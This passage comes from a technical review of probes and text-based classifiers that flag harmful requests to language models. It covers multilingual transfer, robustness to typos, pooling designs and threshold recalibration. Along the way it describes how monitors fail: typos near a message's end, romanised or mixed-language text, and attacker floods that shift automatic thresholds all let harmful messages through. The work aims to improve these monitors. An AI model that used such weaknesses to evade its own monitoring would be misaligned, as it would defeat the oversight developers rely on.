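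The mistake is probably only in the description. If both groups had actually been safe, a probe would be unlikely to have reached an AUROC of 0.997 in English. The prompt counts also match the sizes of the unsafe and safe halves of XSTest.

A more serious problem is that the harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones. Balani and Panda attribute the lower AUROC to the hard negatives, but some of the drop could come from the harmful prompts. AdvBench consists of blunt instructions, whereas every XSTest prompt is a single-sentence question, and harmful questions may be harder to recognise. Testing the same harmful prompts with both kinds of negatives would separate the two effects.

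Testing on translations of the training prompts also overstates how well the probe would transfer to new messages. A probe with 3,584 weights can partly memorise 450 English prompts. If a French translation produces nearly the same activation as its English original, the probe will classify it correctly even if it learned little about harm in general. The English scores come from cross-validation, so they don't have this advantage. The French score may therefore be too high, and part of the gap between French and Amharic may reflect how closely the translations' activations match those of the English originals.

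Translation may also have changed what some prompts mean. XSTest relies heavily on figures of speech and English words with two meanings. Its safe prompts include questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to make someone explode with laughter. A literal translation of the second question could sound violent, while a good one might use an idiom with no violent word. In either case, the translated prompt would no longer test what the English one did.

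### Translation quality and tokens per word

Balani and Panda checked the translations by having the same system translate them back into English. They compared the results with the originals using chrF, which measures the overlap between short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Amharic had the lowest score, 55.5, and the largest drop in AUROC between the easy and hard conditions. Without Amharic, chrF was not significantly related to the drop in AUROC on Qwen.

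Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same chrF scores for translation quality (68.6, 67.7 and 67.6), but on Qwen the probe lost 0.208 AUROC in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Differences in translation quality that chrF can detect therefore don't explain why the probe did so much worse in Telugu.

However, translating back can hide the errors that matter most here. A system that translates an English idiom word for word may turn it back into the same idiom, and chrF will be high even if the translation made no sense to a speaker of the language. The results on Aya don't resolve this, because Balani and Panda used the same translations for both models.

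A partial correlation measures how strongly two quantities are related after removing the linear effect of a third. Controlling for chrF, the partial correlation between resource level and lost AUROC was 0.70 on Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.71 on Aya (p = 0.032). The reported p-values appear to be slightly too low because the calculation doesn't account for the control variable. With nine languages and one control, the correct values are about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline by the usual 0.05 standard.

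Tokens per word may explain part of the remaining effect. The correlation between tokens per word and lost AUROC was 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, though only the Aya correlation was statistically significant. When Balani and Panda controlled for both chrF and tokens per word, the correlation with resource level fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither was significant. The correlation with tokens per word wasn't significant either after they controlled for chrF and resource level.

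Nine languages are too few to separate these causes. Languages with little web text also tend to have worse translations and more tokens per word, and only three of the nine are low-resource. However, Hindi takes slightly more tokens per word than Amharic on Qwen but lost only 0.069 AUROC, compared with 0.416 for Amharic, so splitting words into many tokens doesn't by itself make a probe fail.

### Whether the information is missing or encoded differently

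Balani and Panda conclude that the model represents harm less well in low-resource languages. Their experiment can't fully establish this because they didn't train a probe in those languages. An English-trained probe would also fail if the model represented harm clearly in Swahili but along a different direction from the one it uses in English.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) come closer to testing this. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 replace the harmful phrases with harmless ones, keeping the sentence structure and length the same. After human reviewers checked the pairs, they translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a separate logistic regression probe for each language on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

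AUROC was at least 0.85 in the high-resource and middle groups, which here include Swahili. Since the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, this suggests that the activations for Swahili contain useful information, and that a probe trained in Swahili could find some of what an English-trained one misses. In the lowest-resource group, AUROC for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to 0.5 in the late layers of all three models. Even training in the target language didn't help a probe that read those layers.

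The high scores may partly reflect the probes detecting particular words. Only one phrase differs between the two prompts in a pair, and AUROC was already high in the early layers, before the model had done much processing. A probe trained on Swahili text could have learned to recognize Swahili words for dangerous things.

Ifebi and colleagues also compared the directions that the probes used. The English harm directions were 40 to 65 degrees from those of other high-resource languages and 85 to 90 degrees from those of the lowest-resource languages. An angle near 90 degrees means that two directions have almost nothing in common. These angles probably overstate the differences between languages, because a probe with several thousand weights and 770 training prompts picks up a good deal of noise. Even two probes trained on different English data would not point in exactly the same direction.

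Oppong and colleagues measured transfer from English by translating Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions that a model should refuse, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each with local expressions and settings.

For each model and language, they calculated the gap between the average harmful and average harmless activations along the English direction, and they report each other language's gap as a percentage of the English gap. At layer 16, this percentage was below 10% for every combination of language and model in their main results except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%.

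A probe can still work in a language where the percentage is small. If the class averages are 4 apart in English and 0.4 apart in Hausa, the percentage is 10. AUROC in Hausa would be only 0.61 if the standard deviation in each class were 1, but 0.998 if it were 0.1, and then the developer would need only a new threshold. Oppong and colleagues also trained English probes, but they report the probes' average confidence on the four languages, which depends on the threshold. Their main results give no AUROC for these probes.

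Some of the percentages were negative, which is harder to explain by scale. On Llama, the figure for Amharic was −7%, so harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. This seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues' finding that their direction separated the classes in Amharic on the same model. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone. Pooling examples from several languages may have made Aziz and colleagues' direction considerably more reliable.

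### Where the four studies agree

All four 2026 studies find that directions that work in English or other high-resource languages give a weaker signal in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues report lower scores, Balani and Panda report worse ranking, and the other two studies find that the English direction captures little of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. None of the four supports using an English probe and its threshold unchanged in Amharic or Yoruba.

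They disagree mainly about how much of the problem a new threshold can solve. It is a reasonable fix when harmful requests are easy to tell from ordinary traffic. The results on XSTest suggest that it won't be enough when many users ask legitimate questions on sensitive topics. In that case, the developer needs training examples in the target language, including harmless ones that resemble the harmful class.

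The agreement also covers a narrow range of models. All four studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each included Qwen 2.5. Larger models may process these languages better, and the direction might then transfer further.

### Probes and multilingual text-based classifiers

Verma and colleagues built OMNIGUARD, a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers that classifies text from the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 57. They trained it on 2,800 English examples translated into half of their 73 languages and ciphers, and compared it with classifiers that use only the text. The strongest of these was PolyGuard, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages.

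On six multilingual test sets, OMNIGUARD was 86.4% accurate on average and PolyGuard 83.2%. But this comparison barely measures false alarms. Practically all the prompts in four of the six sets must be harmful, because another classifier in the study flagged almost nothing and scored close to 0% on them. A classifier that flagged every message would score about 100% on those four sets.

The results are different on the four sets that contain both harmful and harmless text, two from the multilingual group and two English sets that Verma and colleagues translated. The Thai figure for PolyGuard is derived from its published average.

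| Test set | Classes | OMNIGUARD accuracy | PolyGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Harmful only | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| XSafety | Harmful only | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| RTP-LX | Harmful only | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Aya Redteaming | Harmful only | 94.3% | 90.3% |
| Thai tweets | Both | 68.7% | 70.5% |
| Ukrainian toxicity | Both | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Jigsaw toxicity, translated | Both | 76.7% | 78.3% |
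| Toxic Text, translated | Both | 75.1% | 76.5% |

PolyGuard was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate on all four sets that mix harmful and harmless inputs. OMNIGUARD's higher average thus comes from sets where false alarms can't lower its score. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned PolyGuard on OMNIGUARD's training languages and tested both on unseen languages. OMNIGUARD again had the higher average, 81.9% compared with 75.1%, but PolyGuard was slightly ahead on the two mixed sets.

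The mixed sets show that a probe can have good recall in many languages and still make a substantial number of errors on harmless text. They don't prove that PolyGuard is the better monitor, because they test detection of toxic language, which is a somewhat different task from recognising requests for dangerous help.

OMNIGUARD's clearer advantages are speed and language coverage. It classified a set of harmful prompts in 0.04 seconds, while PolyGuard took 410 seconds. The 0.04 seconds excludes the time to run Llama, which the service is assumed to be running anyway. Developers can also apply a probe to any language the main model handles, including languages that a text-based classifier may not support. According to Aziz and colleagues, PolyGuard doesn't officially cover Swahili, Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala.

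A larger probe may not be necessary. Aziz and colleagues retrained OMNIGUARD on their own high-resource data and fine-tuned it with the same few target-language examples they used for their ten-direction classifier. The simpler classifier did about as well or better, especially on Qwen.

### Mixed-language, romanised and natively written messages

Most of these results come from prompts machine-translated from English. Real users may write in a local dialect, switch languages mid-sentence, or type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. They may also ask about dangers that no English dataset covers.

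Aziz and colleagues ran the most useful tests on text that people had written or edited. They used MultiJail, which contains harmful prompts translated by native speakers, and IndoSafety, which covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote some of the IndoSafety prompts about local concerns, such as regional separatism, and edited machine translations for the rest.

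The classifiers were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the harmful and harmless classes. On Gemma, the best classifiers reached 0.93 on MultiJail and 0.90 on IndoSafety with at most one target-language example per class. On IndoSafety, the best score was 0.89 on Qwen but only 0.71 on Llama. The classifiers had the most trouble with requests involving privacy leaks, misleading information and users' overreliance on a chatbot. These requests contain fewer obviously dangerous words than requests for weapons.

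Neither dataset provides matching harmless prompts, so Aziz and colleagues again used machine-translated Alpaca instructions, which are ordinary requests. The harmful prompts were partly native text, so a probe could have separated the two sets by source or topic. The test shows that the probes recognise natively written harm, but it provides little evidence about false alarms on natively written harmless messages.

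In the experiment by Oppong and colleagues, local wording mattered less than the language itself. For Swahili on Llama, the share of the English gap was 27.3% with corrected translations and 27.7% with localised versions. With localised versions, the share fell from 8.6% to 6.6% for Twi on Qwen and from 1.0% to −2.2% for Hausa on Qwen, though the corrected Hausa translations already gave almost no signal. Adapting a prompt to the culture doesn't seem to do much more harm when transfer has already failed, but it might matter more in a language where the probe works.

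*Minionese* includes mixed-language and romanised text, but Ifebi and colleagues present probe results only for ordinary translations. For the mixed-language and romanised text, they report results on refusal. To make the mixed-language prompts, they translated only the phrase that made the sentence harmful and left the rest in English. Llama failed to refuse 82% of these prompts when the phrase was in Yoruba and 85% when it was in Zulu, so the English context was evidently not enough for the model to refuse reliably.

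Romanising a language that normally uses another script had an even larger effect. Llama failed to refuse 15% of harmful prompts in ordinary Hindi and 99% in romanised Hindi. However, Ifebi and colleagues count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even an irrelevant reply from a model that misunderstood the prompt. Their figures for languages already written in Latin letters look unreliable, because they appear to report failure rates of 0% for both Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic on Qwen, yet place these rates 38 and 44 points, respectively, below the same English baseline.

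Ifebi and colleagues believe that romanisation destroys the representation of harm before it can trigger a refusal. If so, a probe would fail on romanised text too, and changing its threshold wouldn't help. But Aziz and colleagues found many cases where a model answered a harmful request even though its activations represented it as harmful. Only a direct test of probes on romanised messages can show whether the representation of harm survives romanisation.

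Mixed-language messages also make language-specific thresholds difficult to use, because a service has to identify each message's language before choosing a threshold. A message that is mostly English with one phrase in Yoruba would probably get the English threshold, even if the Yoruba phrase is the only harmful part and lowers the score. Using the lower Yoruba threshold for every message would catch more of these cases, but it would also cause more false alarms on ordinary English text.

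## Typing errors and other noisy text

"Noisy data" can mean errors in the text or errors in the labels. A wrong label in the training set distorts the weights that a probe learns, while a typing error in a user's message changes the activation that the probe receives but not its weights. Myra Deng's remark about noisy data at Rakuten could refer to either kind of error, but Goodfire's experiment tested only wrong labels.

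Typing errors most affect probes that use a single token. David and colleagues tested a probe that uses the last token of each message. About three typing errors near the end reduced the share of malicious prompts it detected from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a 1% false-positive rate. In most cases, the language model still interpreted the request correctly. Probes that pool over the whole message lost almost no accuracy from the same errors, though one of them performed badly when typos appeared throughout the text.

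### How far a typo moves an activation

David and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts, replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and compared the activations with and without the typo. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation at the misspelled token changed direction by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, while its length stayed about the same. Some change in direction is unavoidable, because the misspelling produces a different token with a different embedding.

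The angle determines how far the activation moves. If two vectors both have length R and the angle between them is θ, then

distance = 2R sin(θ/2)

Suppose the activation for the correct word is (10, 0) and a typo rotates it by 50 degrees, to (6.4, 7.7). The typo has then moved the activation by 2 · 10 · sin(25°) = 8.5, or 85% of its length. A rotation of 5 degrees would move it by only 0.9.

The effect on the probe's score also depends on w. The 50-degree turn lowers w · x from 10 to 6.4 if w = (1, 0), and raises it from 0 to 7.7 if w = (0, 1). If the activation moves at right angles to w, the score doesn't change, even if the turn is large.

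The effect fades quickly after the typo. In Llama, the angle fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, and the deepest layers tested in the other two models showed the same pattern. Two typos about two tokens apart had around 1.6 times the effect of one.

A last-token probe reads the marker that ends the user's message, which never contains a typo itself. How much its input changes depends on how close the errors are to the end:

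| Change to the message | Distance from the last token | Angle at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Typo from a neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Full stop instead of a question mark | 1 token | 7.9° |
| A different prompt | | 34.6° |

In a short message, few tokens follow a typo, so its effect on the activations has little chance to fade. In one example, misspelling "France" in a one-line question about the country's capital rotated the activation at the last token by 44.2 degrees. That is more than the average angle between the activations for two different prompts, but Llama still answered correctly.

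*Latent Undertow* measured a turn of 43 to 56 degrees at the misspelled token, although its discussion gives this range for the last token. A single ordinary error usually has a much smaller effect at the end of the message, as the table shows.

### Why a new threshold doesn't restore accuracy

For the probe tests, David and colleagues used about 168,000 prompts from their 29 public datasets, roughly a third of them malicious. They trained a linear probe on the original text, using the last token's activation at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then added up to five kinds of error to each test message:

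- a full stop in place of the final question mark
- a typo in the last word
- another typo at least three words earlier
- a stray capital letter before a punctuation mark
- a missing or extra full stop at the end

Not every error could apply to every message, and the average was 3.3 changed characters.

| Measure | Original text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |
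| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, missed attacks rose from 26 to 146 per 1,000. AUROC barely changed, because the share of malicious–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose only from 0.20% to 0.75%. But to be caught at that false-positive rate, a malicious message must score higher than nearly all harmless ones, so a few misplaced scores can greatly increase the number of missed attacks.

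The 85.4% already reflects a new threshold, set so that 1% of the harmless messages with errors raise an alarm. If a developer lowered the threshold until 5% of them did, the probe would catch 96.7% of attacks, still slightly fewer than it caught in the original text with a 1% false alarm rate.

Typos shift the scores by different amounts, so a new threshold would not correct for them. The typical message's score hardly changed, but the scores of one in twenty malicious messages fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of one in twenty harmless messages rose by at least 0.185.

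Suppose a probe scores two malicious messages at 0.95 each and a harmless one at 0.30. With typos added, the first malicious message still scores 0.95, but the second drops to 0.46 and the harmless one rises to 0.49. Any threshold low enough to catch both malicious messages now also flags the harmless one.

A more complex classifier doesn't solve the problem either. A small neural network that used the same last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe.

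### Five pooling designs

David and colleagues compared the last-token probe with four designs that read more of the message. They also added a much harsher test, with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points of TPR at 1% FPR each design lost, with the standard deviation across five training runs on different splits of the data.

| Probe design | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
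|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 4.5 ± 0.3 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 16.8 ± 1.3 |
| Neural network, attention over all tokens | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Neural network, MultiMax over all tokens | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 3.9 ± 1.4 |

Even a simple mean works well when the errors are all near the end. If typos lower the scores of three tokens in a 40-token message by 4 each, the mean falls by only 3 · 4 / 40 = 0.3. If they lower the scores of 20 tokens by 4 each, the mean falls by 2, and it would fall by the same amount in a longer message with the same share of damaged tokens.

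Attention and MultiMax probes can rely on the tokens that still give a clear signal. MultiMax uses only the highest scores, so damage to other tokens matters little if one informative token is intact. The results vary too much to show which of the two designs is better, and their lead over the mean of the last 16 tokens is also uncertain.

The last-token probe's performance dropped less when half the words had typos than when there were only about three errors near the end. This may be because the errors near the end were in the last word and the final punctuation. Typos in every second word left the punctuation unchanged, and often the last word as well.

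### Training on errors and reading after a suffix

A developer who wants to keep a last-token probe can train it on text with errors. David and colleagues gave each training message a random combination of one to four kinds of error, then tested the new probe on the same set of errors as before. It caught 93.8% of malicious prompts, compared with 97.5% in the original text. The training recovered about 70% of the loss without reducing accuracy on correct text. But the training errors closely resembled the test errors, so the probe might do worse on kinds of mistakes the developer didn't anticipate.

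The other remedy uses the fact that a typo's effect fades. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the user's message and stores its intermediate results for each token, as it normally does, in what is called the KV cache.
2. The system adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the message.
3. The probe reads the activation at the end of this suffix, where a typo in the last word is now about 30 tokens away.
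4. The system discards the results for the suffix, and the model writes its reply as if the suffix had never been there.

With a probe trained to read at this position, detection fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%. The suffix also improved detection on correct text. It worked better as a separate system message, since putting it in the user's message roughly doubled the remaining angle.

The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds when requests were processed one at a time. For 32 short requests processed together, it added 71 milliseconds to the 201 milliseconds needed to read them, an increase of about a third. The percentage increase was much smaller for long messages.

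These results all come from cross-validation on familiar datasets. In the leave-one-dataset-out tests, the suffix was less successful against typos:

| Probe and test data | Original text | Errors near the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, familiar datasets | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Last token, trained on errors, familiar datasets | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| After the suffix, familiar datasets | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |
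| Last token, new datasets | 38.9% | 35.4% | 3.5 |
| After the suffix, new datasets | 47.2% | 42.7% | 4.5 |

On new datasets, the suffix raised detection in messages with and without typos, but it didn't reduce the loss from typos. It may still be worth using, since with it the probe caught more attacks in messages with typos than the ordinary last-token probe caught in messages without them. The claim in *Latent Undertow* that the suffix closes 95% of the gap applies only to familiar datasets.

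The ordinary probe's average loss is only 3.5 points partly because it caught almost nothing on some of the seven datasets even without typos, so its score there could barely fall. On the two datasets where it caught most attacks, typos lowered its score by 8.1 and 11.2 points. The small average therefore doesn't show that typos matter less on new data. Still, typos lowered the score far less on average than the move to new datasets did.

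### How closely the tests resemble real typing

David and colleagues generated all the errors with a program and don't claim that the combination matches what real users type. They cite an estimate by Wang and colleagues (2024) that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammar errors. But for a last-token probe, the position of an error matters as much as how common errors are. A typo placed at random in a 100-token message has a 10% chance of being in the last ten tokens. So the 12-point loss is probably too high an estimate for long messages with a few scattered typos. It may be more realistic for short chat messages, where people often leave out the final punctuation.

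They also checked whether the errors changed what the messages meant, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare all three models' replies to 100 prompts with and without errors. It judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. With errors near the end, the replies themselves were equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and type of prompt. With a typo in every second word, that fell to between 50% and 76%, so the harsher test sometimes changed the model's behaviour as well as the probe's score.

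The probe results come only from layer 31, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while many developers prefer a middle layer. The activations turned by similar amounts in all three models, but probes on the other two might not lose as much accuracy. The probe may also have learned formatting shortcuts from its public training datasets, which could explain some of the 12-point loss. If nearly every prompt in a dataset ends with a question mark, for example, the probe could rely on that and lose accuracy when the final punctuation changes.

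All three researchers work at Zenity, a security company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But they used public data and released their code, so their results are much easier to check than Rakuten's.

### How models recover misspelled words

A typo often splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama2-7B puts such pieces back together. Attention first brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one. A feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then adds a representation of the whole word.

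Kaplan and colleagues measured how often this works by comparing the activation at the last piece with the embedding of every word in the model's vocabulary. When they split correctly spelled words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the closest match at the best layer was the right word more than 80% of the time. For words with typos, the rate fell to about 40%, and about a third of them didn't match the right word at any layer.

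Whether a model recovers a word also depends on where the word is split. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama2-7B recognised "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d", where it seemed to treat the "d" as the start of a new word. They also trained a linear probe on early layers to predict whether the model would recover a word, which reached an AUROC of 0.97 on natural text. They tested only correctly spelled words with unusual splits, so it isn't clear how well this probe would work on typos.

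A model can also use the rest of the sentence to work out a misspelled word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). They tested each model only on definitions it had answered correctly without typos. With a typo in one important word, Gemma 2 still answered correctly 86% of the time in its 2-billion-parameter version, 93% in its 9-billion version and 95% in its 27-billion version.

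Tsuji and colleagues then looked for neurons that respond strongly to typos. Those in the middle layers seemed to use the wider context, while those in the early and late layers used nearby tokens. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with typos and from 100% to 84% on correctly spelled ones. These neurons therefore do more than repair spelling.

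Large models can stay accurate on much more heavily damaged text. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths problems in which every character was a separate token. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, but from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3-0.6B.

When Zhuo and colleagues also added meaningless characters throughout the text, the models became less accurate as inputs got longer. In one problem they examined, the activations grew less similar to those for the original text as the input went on. The effect of constant noise therefore seems to build up, even though the effect of a single typo fades. This may be why no pooling design in *Latent Undertow* fully withstood a typo in every second word.

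These studies suggest how a model can understand a message that its probe misclassifies. The model can work out the intended word over many layers and later tokens, while a last-token probe reads one activation at one layer. That activation may contain enough information for a correct reply and still differ from those the probe learned to classify.

### When the information itself becomes harder to read

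Even a probe trained on the altered text sometimes does worse. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether activations still separate true statements from false ones after changes such as typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order and translation. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance can't come from a mismatch between correctly spelled training text and misspelled test text.

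They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model. Perplexity is higher for text that is harder to predict. For example, it is 20 if the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20. On a set of simple statements, linear and non-linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B both started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose.

Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. This method declined faster, with a slope of −0.64 on their standardised scale, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. Reading the activations was therefore more robust than asking the model, at least on this dataset. The slopes combine all the types of change, so they don't isolate the effect of typos.

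A larger model didn't make the probes more robust. Among the models compared on the simple statements, the non-linear probe's accuracy fell fastest on Llama-3.1-70B and slowest on Gemma-3-4B. In the study by Tsuji and colleagues, the larger models were better at answering despite typos, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that their activations are easier for a probe to classify.

Judging truth also requires the model to recall a fact, which may be more fragile than recognising a malicious request. The results still suggest a limit to training probes on text with errors, because a probe can't learn from information that is no longer in the activations.

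### Text-based classifiers under similar noise

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that most research on the robustness of text-based safety classifiers has studied deliberate attacks. There is less evidence on natural variation in wording.

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tested text-based classifiers on 900 Polish texts before and after adding noise. The noise included keyboard typos, missing accents, errors typical of scanned text, and missing, extra or swapped characters, and affected about 8% of the characters on average. The table gives F1 for separating safe from unsafe text, averaged over the two classes.

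| Classifier | Original text | Text with noise |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on the Polish dataset | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned with added translated data | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| LlamaGuard 3, fine-tuned on the Polish dataset | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.812 | 0.559 |

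HerBERT, a small Polish language model, lost the least performance on noisy text. Training it on more than 140,000 additional examples, mostly machine-translated, slightly improved its results on the original text but worsened them on the noisy version. A developer who tested only on correctly spelled text would have chosen the less robust classifier. The larger prompted models weren't reliably robust either, since GPT-4.1 lost far more performance than GPT-4o-mini.

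Most texts in this dataset are replies written by language models, which rarely make typing errors. The test therefore shows how the classifiers respond to damaged text, but not how they would perform on messages from Polish users.

These figures also don't show whether probes or text-based classifiers handle typos better. Krasnodębska and colleagues report F1 on Polish text, while David and colleagues report detection at a 1% false-positive rate on mostly English prompts, and the errors differ too. F1 could hide a large drop in detection at a strict threshold, as AUROC did for the last-token probe. A fair comparison would run both kinds of classifier on the same messages, with the same errors and the same limit on the false-positive rate.

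### Slang, speech transcripts and scanned text

The Polish test mixes scanning errors with other kinds of noise, so the results don't show how much damage scanning errors cause on their own. Scanned documents can have errors on every page. For a probe, such documents are closer to the test with a typo in every second word than to a chat message with a few mistakes, so averaging over all the tokens would be risky.

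Informal spelling can be as hard for models to process as a typo. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested language models on Bangla written in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. The average share of appropriate replies fell from 78.3% to 68.0% when the prompts used Latin letters. Models that classified the prompts more accurately also tended to reply more appropriately. Like the results for romanised Hindi, these are about the models' own behaviour, not a probe's.

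Slang differs from typing errors because its spelling may be consistent and the model may represent the word well. The more likely problem is that the synthetic training data contains too little slang. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues included slang among their training styles but didn't measure its effect separately.

Speech transcripts can contain words that are spelled correctly but wrong, such as "flour" for "flower". The model then has no misspelling to correct, and the wrong word may fit the sentence well enough to change its meaning. Automatic transcripts may also have no punctuation. A probe that passes a test with keyboard typos could still fail on transcripts, so a developer who expects spoken input should test on real ones.

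## Repairing a deployed probe with new thresholds, real examples and a second classifier

Harmful messages are usually so rare that most of a probe's flags are wrong, even if it works as well in production as it did in tests. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If a probe did equally well on a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, it would catch 430 harmful messages and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04% for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

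### What a new threshold can repair

As the two-feature example showed, a new threshold can correct a uniform shift in the scores but not a loss of separation between the classes.

When harmful messages are rare, the share of all messages that the probe flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate, so a developer can set a threshold without any labels. To get a false-positive rate of about 1%, the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of recent messages score above it.

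Suppose harmless messages average a score of 0 and harmful ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 75% recall. The table shows what happens after each of four shifts.

| Change in scores | Old threshold: recall | Old threshold: false alarms | Threshold reset from traffic: recall | Threshold reset from traffic: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
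| Both classes rise by 1 | 95% | 9% | 75% | 1% |
| Both classes fall by 1 | 37% | 0.04% | 75% | 1% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 1 | 75% | 9% | 37% | 1% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 37% | 1% | 37% | 1% |

Resetting the threshold fully corrects for the first two shifts. For the other two, it keeps false alarms at 1% but leaves recall at 37%. The last shift is also very hard to notice, because a change in 1,000 messages barely affects the distribution of a million scores. Measuring recall requires labelled harmful examples.

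Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds this way for Anthropic's text-based classifiers, choosing ones that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the two systems with these thresholds refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. The WildChat thresholds were therefore roughly right for Anthropic's users, but a developer with access to live scores could set more accurate ones.

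Estimating a low flag rate requires a large sample. At a 0.1% flag rate, only five of 5,000 messages score above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the target. Anthropic tested its original classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and reported a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, which corresponds to 19 conversations.

Recalculating the threshold automatically would be risky. If an attacker sent 20,000 harmful messages in a day, the probe might correctly flag more than 1% of traffic, and a rule that kept the flag rate at 1% would raise the threshold and let more attacks through. A sudden change in the flag rate is a reason to read some of the flagged messages before changing anything. Using one threshold for all traffic also assumes that all of it shifts in the same way, which isn't true across languages.

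### Adding real examples to synthetic data

When the scores no longer separate the classes well, the probe needs new weights, and a few real examples can help considerably. McKenzie and colleagues trained their synthetic-data probes for 20 more passes on real samples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. These samples came from the same four collections as some of the test conversations.

Adding as few as 32 real samples improved the mean AUROC. The synthetic data helped less as the number of real samples grew, but even with 256 real samples, probes trained first on synthetic data did better than probes trained only on the real samples. Training on both kinds of data together, with each real sample repeated five times, worked slightly worse than training on the synthetic data first and then on the real samples.

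This experiment shows how much a probe can gain from real examples that closely match its future traffic. Samples from one product might help less with another. McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the text-based classifiers on the same samples, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes benefit more than those classifiers would.

Finding 32 suitable examples can take much more work than labeling them. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a developer would have to read about 16,000 random messages to find 16 harmful ones. Reading only flagged messages would reduce that to about 390 at the 4% precision above, but the developer would find only the kinds of harm that the probe already detects. A more useful collection would also include harmful messages that the probe missed, found through a second classifier, user reports or investigations.

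Privacy rules can limit this approach or, as at Rakuten, rule it out. Kramár and colleagues first removed personal data from Gemini traffic, which is practical for a probe that detects cyberattacks but would remove the positive examples for a probe that detects personal data. Replacing real names and numbers with invented ones would preserve the format of the messages, but it requires finding every real one first.

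Setting a threshold from traffic is easier to reconcile with such rules, because the developer needs to keep only the scores. Stored activations are more sensitive because they can reveal where a message contains a name or an address, as the Rakuten probes show.

### Sending uncertain messages to a second classifier

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a more expensive classifier for the rest. McKenzie and colleagues tested one that works as follows:

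1. The probe scores every message.
2. The system ranks the scores and selects the k% of messages closest to the median.
3. A text-based classifier scores the selected messages.
4. The final score is the average of the two scores for these messages and the probe's score for all others.

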